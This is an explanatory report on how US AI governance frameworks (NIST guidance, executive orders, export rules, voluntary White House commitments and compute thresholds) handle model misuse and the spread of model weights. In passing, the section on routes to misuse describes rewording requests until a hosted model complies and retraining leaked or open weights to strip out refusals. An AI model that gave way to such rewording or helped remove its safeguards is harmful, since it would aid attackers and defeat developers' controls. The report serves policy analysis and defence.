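# How US AI Governance Frameworks Cover Model Misuse and Proliferation

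## What misuse and proliferation are, and which US measures have legal force

The United States governs artificial intelligence (AI) models through federal principles and technical guidance, promises by companies, presidential orders, export regulations, criminal statutes and state laws. Many of these measures carry no penalties. Two of the dangers they address are misuse and proliferation. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model by a person or group to cause harm. Proliferation is the spread of a model or its capabilities to people whom its developer or government does not control.

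The definition of misuse excludes accidents and cases where a model acts against its developer's wishes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, defines misuse in much the same way. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the generation of child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. NIST measures risk by combining the probability of a harm with its size, and counts only what the model adds to the tools an attacker already has. It also notes that a serious attack requires a series of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, so controlling those materials can reduce misuse of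 a model without changing the model.

Proliferation is a concern because developers lose control over how their models are used, even though most people who download a model do something harmless or useful with it. That control depends on who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that, with the architecture, make up a working model. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users reach the model over the internet, so it can read suspicious requests, refuse them and close the account. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model privately and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. NIST warns that once weights are widely available, the options for preventing further sharing and modification are "severely limited".

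### Five routes to misuse and spread

1. Abuse of a hosted model. A subscriber asks a chatbot for code to break into a company's network, meets a refusal, and rewords the request until the model complies. Models trained to decline harmful requests often give way to this kind of rewording, according to NIST.

2. Open-weight release. The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, did this with its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, under a licence that lets users modify the model and run it on their own machines, as Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported.

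3. Theft or leak of weights. An engineer with access to the files copies them to a private drive and sells them, or an intruder takes them from outside.

4. Distillation. A rival firm puts millions of questions to a hosted model and trains its own model on the answers, which passes on some of the first model's abilities. The technique itself is ordinary. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes using it to merge its own specialist models into one. It becomes a proliferation problem when the model that supplies the answers belongs to someone who has not agreed.

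5. Access by foreign users. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed the US developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The directive turned on who could use the models. Nobody had to obtain the weights for it to apply.

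A measure against one route can easily miss another. NIST separates unauthorized use, where someone abuses access they legitimately hold (the chatbot subscriber), from unauthorized access, where someone breaks in or takes information that would help to recreate the model (the thief). Distillation has elements of both, because the rival firm may hold a valid account yet leave with the means to rebuild part of the model. Open-weight release fits neither term, since everyone who downloads the weights has permission. A rule against break-ins would therefore cover the thief but not the downloader, and its application to the distiller would be open to dispute.

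### The ladder of legal force

US measures on AI range from nonbinding statements to statutes that carry prison sentences. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Example | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | No one | Nothing |
| Technical framework | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | No one, unless a law or contract adopts it | Nothing by itself |
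| Company commitment | Promises that leading developers made to the White House (2023) | The company, by its own word | Mostly embarrassment, though a false public claim can bring a consumer-protection case |
| Executive order | Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Chiefly federal agencies | Discipline inside the executive branch |
| Regulation | Export Administration Regulations | Everyone within their scope | Fines, loss of export privileges, prosecution |
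| Statute | The federal computer-crime law, 18 U.S.C. 1030 | Everyone within its scope | Prosecution and civil suits |

A regulation gets its legal force from a statute, and so does an agency's lawful order to a single company, such as the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic. State statutes are also binding unless federal law overrides them (preemption).

Executive orders cause the most confusion because some have the force of law and others do not. No statute gives the President a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Courts reviewing these orders often use a framework from a 1952 Supreme Court case about the seizure of steel mills. Under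 it, the President's power is greatest where Congress has authorised the action, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest where Congress has opposed it.

A President can order federal agencies to test models, to prioritize prosecuting certain crimes, or to write regulations under existing statutes. The government can also set requirements through its purchasing contracts, but these bind only companies that choose to sell to it. For example, a national security memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to use contract clauses, among other means, to prevent any vendor from switching off an AI system on which the military depends.

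A President cannot create a new crime, fine or licence for private developers by executive order alone. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department, but it relied on a 1950 statute, the Defense Production Act, for the authority to do so. A later President can generally revoke any earlier order, as Richards notes, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025, after fifteen months.

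Executive orders can still put indirect pressure on companies. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 offers developers a voluntary framework for showing advanced models to the government before release. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers who stay out of the framework still cannot opt out of the National Security Agency's assessment of their models' hacking abilities. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. That offers developers little reassurance, because it limits only one section of one order and leaves the government's statutory powers unchanged. The Commerce Department issued its directive to Anthropic ten days after the order.

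### A coverage test

For each of these instruments, officials and compliance leads mostly need to know whom and what it covers, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what happens if someone violates it. NIST's misuse guidance is a simple first example.

1. Whom and what does it reach? Mainly the original developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (a parameter is one of the learned numbers in the weights) that perform well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that threaten public safety. Cloud companies, hosting platforms and others get shorter advice. Smaller specialised models fall outside, even though NIST acknowledges that people can misuse those as well.

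2. What does it require? Nothing. It recommends seven objectives, which run from forecasting how people might misuse a planned model to publishing what the developer has done about it. Some of the advice is demanding. If a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the developer should build it only once the risk of theft is sufficiently low, and should halt further development if that risk rises.

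3. Who checks? No one outside the company. NIST suggests records that a developer could keep or share, and leaves it to the developer to decide which practices are appropriate.

4. What follows a breach? Nothing, since there is no obligation to breach.

The document's standing is weak even for guidance. It is a second public draft, and NIST invited comments on it until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The draft cites Executive Order 14110 as one of its authorities, but President Trump revoked that order in the month the draft appeared.

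The federal computer-crime statute is nearly the opposite of the NIST draft. It forbids anyone to break into a computer, with or without AI. Federal prosecutors enforce it, and a conviction can mean prison. But it places no duties on the developer whose model helped the intruder. The draft therefore covers far more of the problem, but the statute has legal force over the narrow part it covers. An analyst who checks only whether a document mentions theft or misuse will tend to overrate the draft.

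### Compute thresholds

The first question of the test is what an instrument reaches, and the answer often depends on a compute threshold. Several rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The usual US threshold is 10^26 operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Executive Order 14110 used it, and so does California's 2025 law on frontier developers.

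Few developers publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it when they know the size of the model and of its training data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each active parameter takes part in for each token, about two as the model makes its prediction and about four more as the training procedure calculates how to correct it.

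"Active" is the word to watch. Most large open-weight models now use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model of 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations,

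or about a tenth of the threshold. Someone who put in the total parameter count by mistake would get about 3.2 × 10^26 and conclude that the model was well over the line.

Other open-weight models are further below it. The table also includes figures for an earlier Moonshot model, from *Kimi K2* (2025), and for a model by the US company Arcee AI, from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

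| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | about 1/10 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | about 1/34 |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | about 1/75 |

Kimi K3 is larger, with 104 billion active parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. It would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, nearly five times DeepSeek's total.

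These figures are rough and probably low. The formula works best for plain, dense models, and it omits some of the computation needed to handle very long texts. It also covers only the main training run, and developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* puts that stage at roughly ten operations per active parameter for each token the model writes. At that rate, DeepSeek would have had to generate about 180 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning to push V4-Pro over the threshold, which seems unlikely.

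A rule triggered at 10^26 therefore misses all three models in the table. DeepSeek says its own model is only three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning, so the rule leaves out some of the models that matter most for misuse through open-weight release.

Even if the threshold were lowered to 10^25, the European Union's figure, the main training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fall about 3% short of it. A threshold of 10^24 would cover all three models, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this could impose unnecessary regulatory burdens. Meanwhile, the number of models above 10^26 is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about two public models above that level in April 2025 and forecast 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. A fixed threshold may therefore cover dozens of models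 and still miss the efficient ones.

Distillation makes training compute even harder to count. A distilled model can take little compute to train because it learns from a larger model that another developer has already trained. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes adding the larger model's compute to that of the distilled model. This seems right in principle, but if a firm distills a competitor's model without permission, only the competitor knows how much compute the larger model took. Disclosure is poor even in simpler cases. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which calls the 10^26 figure arbitrary, notes that most well-known commercial models have no published compute figures.

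Compute thresholds are useful because a developer can calculate a model's compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. They are a reasonable first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends them for that purpose. They are a poor guide to which models are safe, however. Executive Order 14409 instead defines its "covered frontier models" by measured hacking ability.

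### Federal policy since 2022

- October 2022: the White House publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- January 2023: NIST issues its AI Risk Management Framework.
- July 2023: leading developers make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- October 2024: Biden issues a national security memorandum on AI.
- January 2025: the Commerce Department issues export rules, known as the AI Diffusion Framework, that cover some models above 10^26 operations.
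- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- May 2025: the Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the Diffusion Framework.
- July 2025: the White House publishes its *AI Action Plan*, built on innovation, infrastructure and international security.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
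- 4 June 2026: a bipartisan House draft would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models.
- 1 August 2026: the deadline arrives for agencies to define a covered frontier model, by the reckoning of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
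- September 2026: Senate negotiators seek a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and preemption of state laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

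## Reading the voluntary frameworks for misuse and spread

Five federal documents recommend how developers and agencies should handle the risks of AI. They are the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), its companion on generative AI (2024), NIST's guidance on misuse (drafts of July 2024 and January 2025) and America's AI Action Plan (July 2025). All five have the same result on half of the coverage test: no outside body checks whether developers follow them, and developers who ignore them face no penalty. They differ in their intended audience and in how much they recommend. Only the misuse drafts discuss people who intend harm at length.

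### Principles for people on the receiving end

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Its five principles are that automated systems should be safe and effective, not discriminate, protect personal data, come with notice and an explanation, and leave people a human alternative. The principles apply to systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, such as software that screens job applicants or sets credit terms.

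The Blueprint therefore protects people about whom a machine makes decisions. Misuse usually doesn't involve such a decision. A person who asks a chatbot how to culture a pathogen is its customer, and the eventual victims may never deal with the system. The closest provision is a line under the safety principle that asks designers to protect people from harms caused by unintended but foreseeable uses. One could stretch that line to cover the pathogen request, but the White House gave no advice on testing for it, and none of the principles concerns published or stolen model weights. In its misuse draft, NIST points to the Blueprint as guidance for risks that the draft leaves out, which seems the right way to read the Blueprint. It is now an archived document of a former administration.

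### Govern, map, measure, manage

Congress asked NIST for a risk framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the agency released one in January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector. Its core is four functions, which would work roughly as follows for a company that plans to release a general-purpose model with a good knowledge of biology.

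- Govern: the company writes its policies, names the people responsible, decides how much risk it will tolerate and plans how to retire a system safely. This function runs through all the others.
- Map: staff describe what the model is for, who will use it and in what setting, then list the ways it could cause harm and estimate how likely and how serious each one is.
- Measure: staff choose tests for the most significant risks and run them, including tests of safety and of security. They also write down which risks they cannot measure.
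- Manage: the company decides what to do about each risk. It can mitigate the risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it, and it should keep the means to switch the system off.

NIST does not set a level of risk that is too high to accept, and leaves that judgement to the organisation. The company in the example could map the danger that its model will help a poisoner, measure it, decide that it is tolerable and release the model, all while following the framework. A competitor with identical test results could cancel the release.

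The framework covers model theft only briefly. One of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI is "secure and resilient", and the full text lists the exfiltration of models among common security concerns. The framework gives no advice on whether a developer should publish a model's weights.

### One weapons risk, from the list to the actions

NIST expected users to adapt the general framework through "profiles", which apply the four functions to a particular setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), numbered AI 600-1, does this for models that generate text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks and suggests actions against them. Each action has a code and is tagged with the risks it addresses.

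The first risk on the list is easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. NIST was concerned that a language model could pull together and interpret public facts, which would most help people without scientific training. It judged the danger modest at the time. Recent studies had found that models were little more help than a search engine in planning a biological attack. NIST was more wary of specialised biological design tools, which may add abilities that chatbots lack.

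The tables list actions tagged CBRN under all four functions. The main ones are below, with the decisions that NIST leaves open.

| Function | Suggested action | What the developer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Before developing a highly capable model, write a plan for testing its CBRN and hacking abilities periodically, and a policy for responding (GV-1.3-003) | Which models are "highly capable", and which result calls for a response |
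| Govern | Plan how to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable (GV-1.3-007) | What is unacceptable |
| Map | Document foreseeable illegal uses that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance (MP-1.1-004) | The tolerance |
| Measure | Verify that the system "properly" handles requests for help with weapons (MS-2.6-006), and test regularly whether users can get round its safeguards (MS-2.6-007) | The pass mark |
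| Manage | Take reasonable measures to find CBRN information in the training data and remove it where appropriate (MG-3.1-004) | What is reasonable |
| Manage | Monitor the system for CBRN risks after release (MG-4.1-002) | How to monitor copies that other people run |

A company that did all of this conscientiously would have a respectable programme. But it could also say that it follows the Profile after writing only a two-page memo under each code, and an outsider would struggle to disprove this.

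Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* puts the total number of actions at more than 200. A count of the tables gives 212, of which 31 carry the CBRN tag. About 55 carry the tag for harmful bias and about 70 the tag for information integrity, which covers false and misleading content (an action can carry several tags). The tags are distributed this way because NIST's public working group concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance, meaning ways to trace where a piece of content came from.

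NIST gives proliferation much less attention than misuse. One suggested action is to assess about a dozen security threats, including model theft and exposed weights, and others involve testing whether an attacker can extract a model by querying it. NIST also suggests that developers document the trade-offs of releasing a model and consider releasing it in stages.

The Profile's reassuring view of biological risk has drawn criticism. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, a commenter complained that the draft relied on a study by the research organisation RAND without mentioning that its results applied only to a model accessed through the developer's own interface. This is a good objection, because someone who holds the weights can train away the refusals that a hosted model keeps. The final text still says that the models available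 at the time offered minimal assistance.

The Profile's age is a bigger problem. NIST limited it to risks for which evidence existed in July 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Models have improved a lot since then, so an analyst should not cite the finding of "minimal assistance" as evidence about a model released in 2026.

### Seven objectives for preventing misuse

The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote AI 800-1, the only one of the five texts that is mainly about misuse. For each of the seven objectives, NIST describes practices and lists the records that would show whether a developer had carried them out. The example below applies the objectives to the same biological risk.

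1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer studies comparable models already in use and what people have done with them. It then writes threat profiles, each of which names an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks for which the model would help, and the resulting harm. An appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests three attackers outside governments: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with a doctorate or similar expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little of either. The developer keeps the profiles, its reasons for choosing them and a risk assessment for each.

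2. Plan to manage the risk. The developer matches each ability it expects to a safeguard, and budgets time and staff for building it. Its records give the criteria for choosing safeguards and the concrete steps it will take if tests show that they are inadequate.

3. Protect the model from unauthorized access. The developer assesses who might steal the model, including its own employees, and applies security to match. One suggested control requires two people to approve access. The developer keeps a summary of its security measures and of any test break-ins.

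4. Measure the risk. Cheap automated tests come first, since they can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are worrying or unclear, the developer pays for better ones, for example a study in which novices use the model to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure with a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent. Testers should push the model to its best performance, if necessary by retraining it. A separate "red team" tries to defeat the safeguards, with at least as much information as a real attacker would have. The records should be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

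5. Mitigate the risk before deployment. The developer estimates what risk remains once the safeguards are in place, and changes or delays the release if that risk is too high. NIST suggests a margin of safety, because attackers go on learning after a release. The developer writes down why it judged the risk acceptable.

6. Monitor and respond. Automated systems look for signs of misuse and people check what they find. The developer rehearses its response to an incident, pays outsiders who report flaws, and promises not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith. It publishes that promise along with its rules for reporting flaws, and keeps a summary of how it monitors each channel through which people get the model.

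7. Disclose. The developer publishes a report on risks and safeguards with each major version of the model, and shares verified cases of misuse with incident databases and other developers. It documents which kinds of incident it reports, and to whom.

The draft is far more specific than the Profile. A regulator with the full set of records could tell whether a developer had taken biological misuse seriously. Like the Profile, though, the draft sets no numerical limits, and the developer still decides how much risk is too much.

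The draft also has a weakness with open-weight models. NIST counts only the risk that a model adds to existing tools, and it reserves detailed chemical and biological threat profiles mainly for models that may improve on those tools. This saves effort on models that add no risk. But every open-weight release permanently adds to what attackers have, so the next model of similar strength will appear to add little. A series of developers could each follow the guidance correctly while the total risk rose. NIST does suggest offering a model through a hosted service before publishing its weights, and working with hosting platforms against versions built for misuse. Those steps help, but the monitoring under the sixth objective largely stops once people run the model on their own machines.

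Industry's main complaint about the 2024 draft was that it asked for things nobody yet knew how to do. SIIA, a software trade association, wanted NIST to label such practices "aspirational". NIST partly conceded the point in a footnote to the second draft, which says that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science. *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked for a way to report misuse after deployment, and the second draft includes a practice for that. The AI Alliance, a coalition that favours open development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, a group that advocates stronger regulation, welcomed the fuller advice to companies elsewhere in the supply chain. Texts on AI risk rarely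 please both sides of the regulation debate, and the draft's voluntary status probably explains some of the goodwill.

### An unfinished draft and a framework under revision

NIST does not appear to have finalised, replaced or withdrawn AI 800-1. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of the consultation in March 2025. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) saying that the draft was still a current initiative as of August 2025, which is weak evidence of activity. The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The numbered series has continued without a final AI 800-1, and an online guide, *NIST AI 600-1*, lists AI 800-4, a March 2026 report on gaps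 in how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment. AI 800-1 is therefore best cited as a draft, with its date.

The main framework differs in that the White House has ordered changes to it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In mid-2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's web page on the subject, still described version 1.0 as "being revised". The deletions do not concern weapons, hacking or theft. They could still narrow the coverage of misuse, because deliberate campaigns of false content ordinarily count as misuse, and many organisations would look for them under the heading of misinformation.

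The Action Plan addresses federal agencies, and it does more about misuse than those deletions suggest. It tells CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It asks defence, homeland-security and intelligence officials to help developers protect their models from hackers and insiders. It also encourages open-weight release. The DNA proposal is the most concrete step against biological misuse in any of the five texts, and it restricts the materials an attacker would need rather than the model. None of these measures is binding until an agency acts, for instance by adding the screening rule to its grant conditions.

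Set against the five routes to misuse and spread, the texts compare as follows.

| Route | AI Bill of Rights | AI RMF 1.0 | Generative AI Profile | AI 800-1 (draft) | AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a hosted model | One general line on foreseeable uses | General risk process | Testing, filtering, monitoring | Main subject | Government evaluations, DNA screening |
| Open-weight release | Nothing | Nothing specific | Consider stages | Host first, then decide | Encourages it |
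| Theft or leak of weights | Nothing | Listed as a concern | One item in a list of threats | A full objective | Help for developers' security |
| Distillation | Nothing | Nothing specific | Tests for model extraction | Protection against extraction | Nothing specific |
| Access by foreign users | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing specific | Export controls on chips, not on access to models |

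NIST's newer work focuses more on the security of AI systems, though a preliminary draft applying its cybersecurity framework to AI also covers defence against attackers who use AI, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. In November 2026, NIST issued a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

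NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) addresses misuse more directly. It announces a report on a May workshop where more than 400 participants discussed incidents arising from misuse and malfunction, as well as attacks on the systems themselves. Participants identified areas for future work on guidance, including resources to help model developers prepare for incidents and a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

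The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", though existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Some agencies still write "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), so searches for current federal guidance should include both terms.

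### Which risks governance documents cover

A close reading of five texts can't show whether they are typical. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have tried to answer that question on a larger scale, using AGORA, CSET's collection of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. At its launch in July 2024, the collection held several hundred documents, with especially thorough coverage of federal laws and regulations from 2020 to 2023, according to *Introducing AGORA*.

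In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted the method on more than 950 of these documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes how they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the rest. The model rated how well each document covered each risk in a standard list that MIT maintains. An April 2026 update raised the total to more than 1,000 documents, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* displays the results from a 23 March snapshot.

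The five risks that the most documents covered were security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five that the fewest documents covered were the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, economic and cultural devaluation of human work, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

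MIT's list has 24 risks, three of which concern malicious use: disinformation and surveillance at scale, fraud and targeted manipulation, and cyberattacks and weapons. None is in the top five or the bottom five, so each ranks between sixth and nineteenth. The published findings don't give document counts for misuse or security, so they don't show how far apart the two are. The security category is also broader than proliferation, since a document about corrupted training data would count towards it even if it didn't mention stolen weights.

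MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that most of the documents are US government proposals, mainly federal ones, and that the language model tended to count a document as covering a risk when it only contained governance language. The team also warns that the high ranking of "governance failure" is unreliable because the model did not interpret the term well enough. A systematic validation study is still under way, and six documents are a small sample for choosing a classifier.

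Anyone judging legal coverage also needs to filter the results by legislative status, because a passage in a bill that died in committee can score as well as one in a criminal statute. For a legislative aide, the project's most practical feature may be its MIT AI Risk Initiative search page, which shows the ratings for a single document. Those ratings can help a reader find documents worth reading, but they do not replace the coverage test.

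### Protection and restraint

A common criticism of these frameworks is that they protect people affected by AI systems better than they restrain people who abuse those systems. This is entirely true of the Blueprint and partly true of the general framework, which asks organisations to manage the consequences of their own systems but offers little help against hostile customers or thieves. In the Generative AI Profile, actions on bias outnumber actions on weapons by almost two to one.

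However, this contrast can be exaggerated. When someone uses an image model to make sexual pictures of a classmate, the victim is both a person affected by an AI system and the target of deliberate abuse, and the Profile suggests filters and policies against such images. A risk framework is also not the natural tool for restraining criminals, because a developer can refuse a request or close an account, but only the state can prosecute.

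Defenders of the NIST approach also argue that the framework should be general because no single text could give useful detail to a hospital, a bank and a frontier laboratory. NIST describes the framework as "use-case agnostic" and meant for organisations to apply in varying degrees. On this view, the lack of detail about weapons in the 2023 framework is not a defect. The profiles partly support this argument. Within eighteen months NIST had produced one that named CBRN weapons as a risk, and six months after that it had a second draft of guidance with an appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

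That defence describes the design accurately, but it depends on somebody adapting the framework. The adaptation that matters most for misuse has been a draft since January 2025, while NIST has moved on to a profile for operators of critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it in April 2026. When companies do the adapting, the problem is different, because the organisation that sets the risk tolerance is usually the one that profits from the release, while most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to it.

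AI 800-1 could still be useful to lawmakers and to agencies that buy AI. It already lists the records a developer would have to produce on threat profiles, tests and the decision to release. A statute or purchasing contract could adopt those lists almost unchanged if it also named someone to read the records and set a penalty for failing to produce them.

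## Checking whether companies keep voluntary commitments

NIST recommends keeping records, but outsiders have no right to see them. Voluntary commitments are easier to check because the company has announced what it will do. An outsider can identify the actions within a commitment that would leave public evidence, search for that evidence and score the results. Missing evidence is hard to interpret, because the company may have done nothing or may have done the work without disclosing it.

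### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments brokered by the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House published the commitments in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Two of them directly concern misuse and proliferation.

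- Misuse testing (commitment 1): companies will have red teams inside and outside the company test their models, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias.
- Weight security (commitment 3): companies will protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They will limit access to staff who need it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment.

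The other six concern sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, publishing reports on new models, researching societal risks, and applying AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The commitment to secure unreleased model weights covers theft but not open-weight release, since a company that publishes its weights no longer has unreleased ones to protect. The 16 signatories do not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

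The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. But Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### From a promise to a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies using a method simple enough for a legislative office to copy.

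1. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. Weight security became three: security controls around the weights, an insider-threat programme, and limits on who can reach the weights.
2. They wrote down what would count as evidence. General cloud security, for example, earns nothing for weight security.
3. They collected documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.
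4. Two authors independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies scored 53.3% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. Their average score for misuse testing was about 35%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk on the White House's list.

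Weight security had the lowest average score, which Wang and colleagues report as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The first figure counts Palantir, which does not appear to develop frontier models, as zero, while the second gives it full marks by default. Leaving Palantir out gives about 18%. The 17% figure is the better one to quote because the higher one gives Palantir full marks for security when it appears to have no frontier model weights to protect.

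Default marks also explain much of the high average for marking AI-generated content (92.2%), because companies whose models produce no audio or images received full marks. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Excluding those indicators lowers its score from 80% to 77%.

### How Google scored 23 out of 30

| Commitment | Points | Where Google lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse testing | 2 of 3 | Tests did not cover tool use and system interaction |
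| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | No sustained channel to government |
| Weight security | 1 of 3 | No information on security controls for Gemini's weights, and no clear sign of an insider-threat programme for Gemini |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 1 of 2 | No new reward scheme, though Google extended its old one to AI |
| Marking AI content | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | Described outside adversarial tests without giving the results |
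| Societal risk research | 4 of 4 | |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | No programme to help citizens understand AI (no company earned this point) |

At least two of these scores are open to challenge. The White House asked companies to create a reward scheme or add AI systems to an existing one. Google added AI systems to its existing scheme, so on a plain reading it kept the promise, but it received half marks because the rubric treats each option as a separate indicator.

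Google's single point for weight security, by contrast, looks generous. It is based on a document about how Google protects its production services in general, while Cohere, another signatory, received nothing for a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure. Removing the point would barely change Google's total of 76.7%, but would cut its weight security score from 33% to zero. Scores for single commitments are therefore much more sensitive to individual grading decisions than the totals are.

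### Not done or not disclosed

A zero in this study means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. Companies had promised to publish information only under the public-reporting commitment, and they have decent reasons not to describe their defences to thieves. The written justifications for the weight-security zeros show how different the cases are:

- Adobe: the researchers found no relevant evidence on any of the three indicators.
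- Meta: the company stated an intention to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started.
- IBM: the company sells security services of this kind to clients, but does not clearly disclose that it uses them in training its own models.

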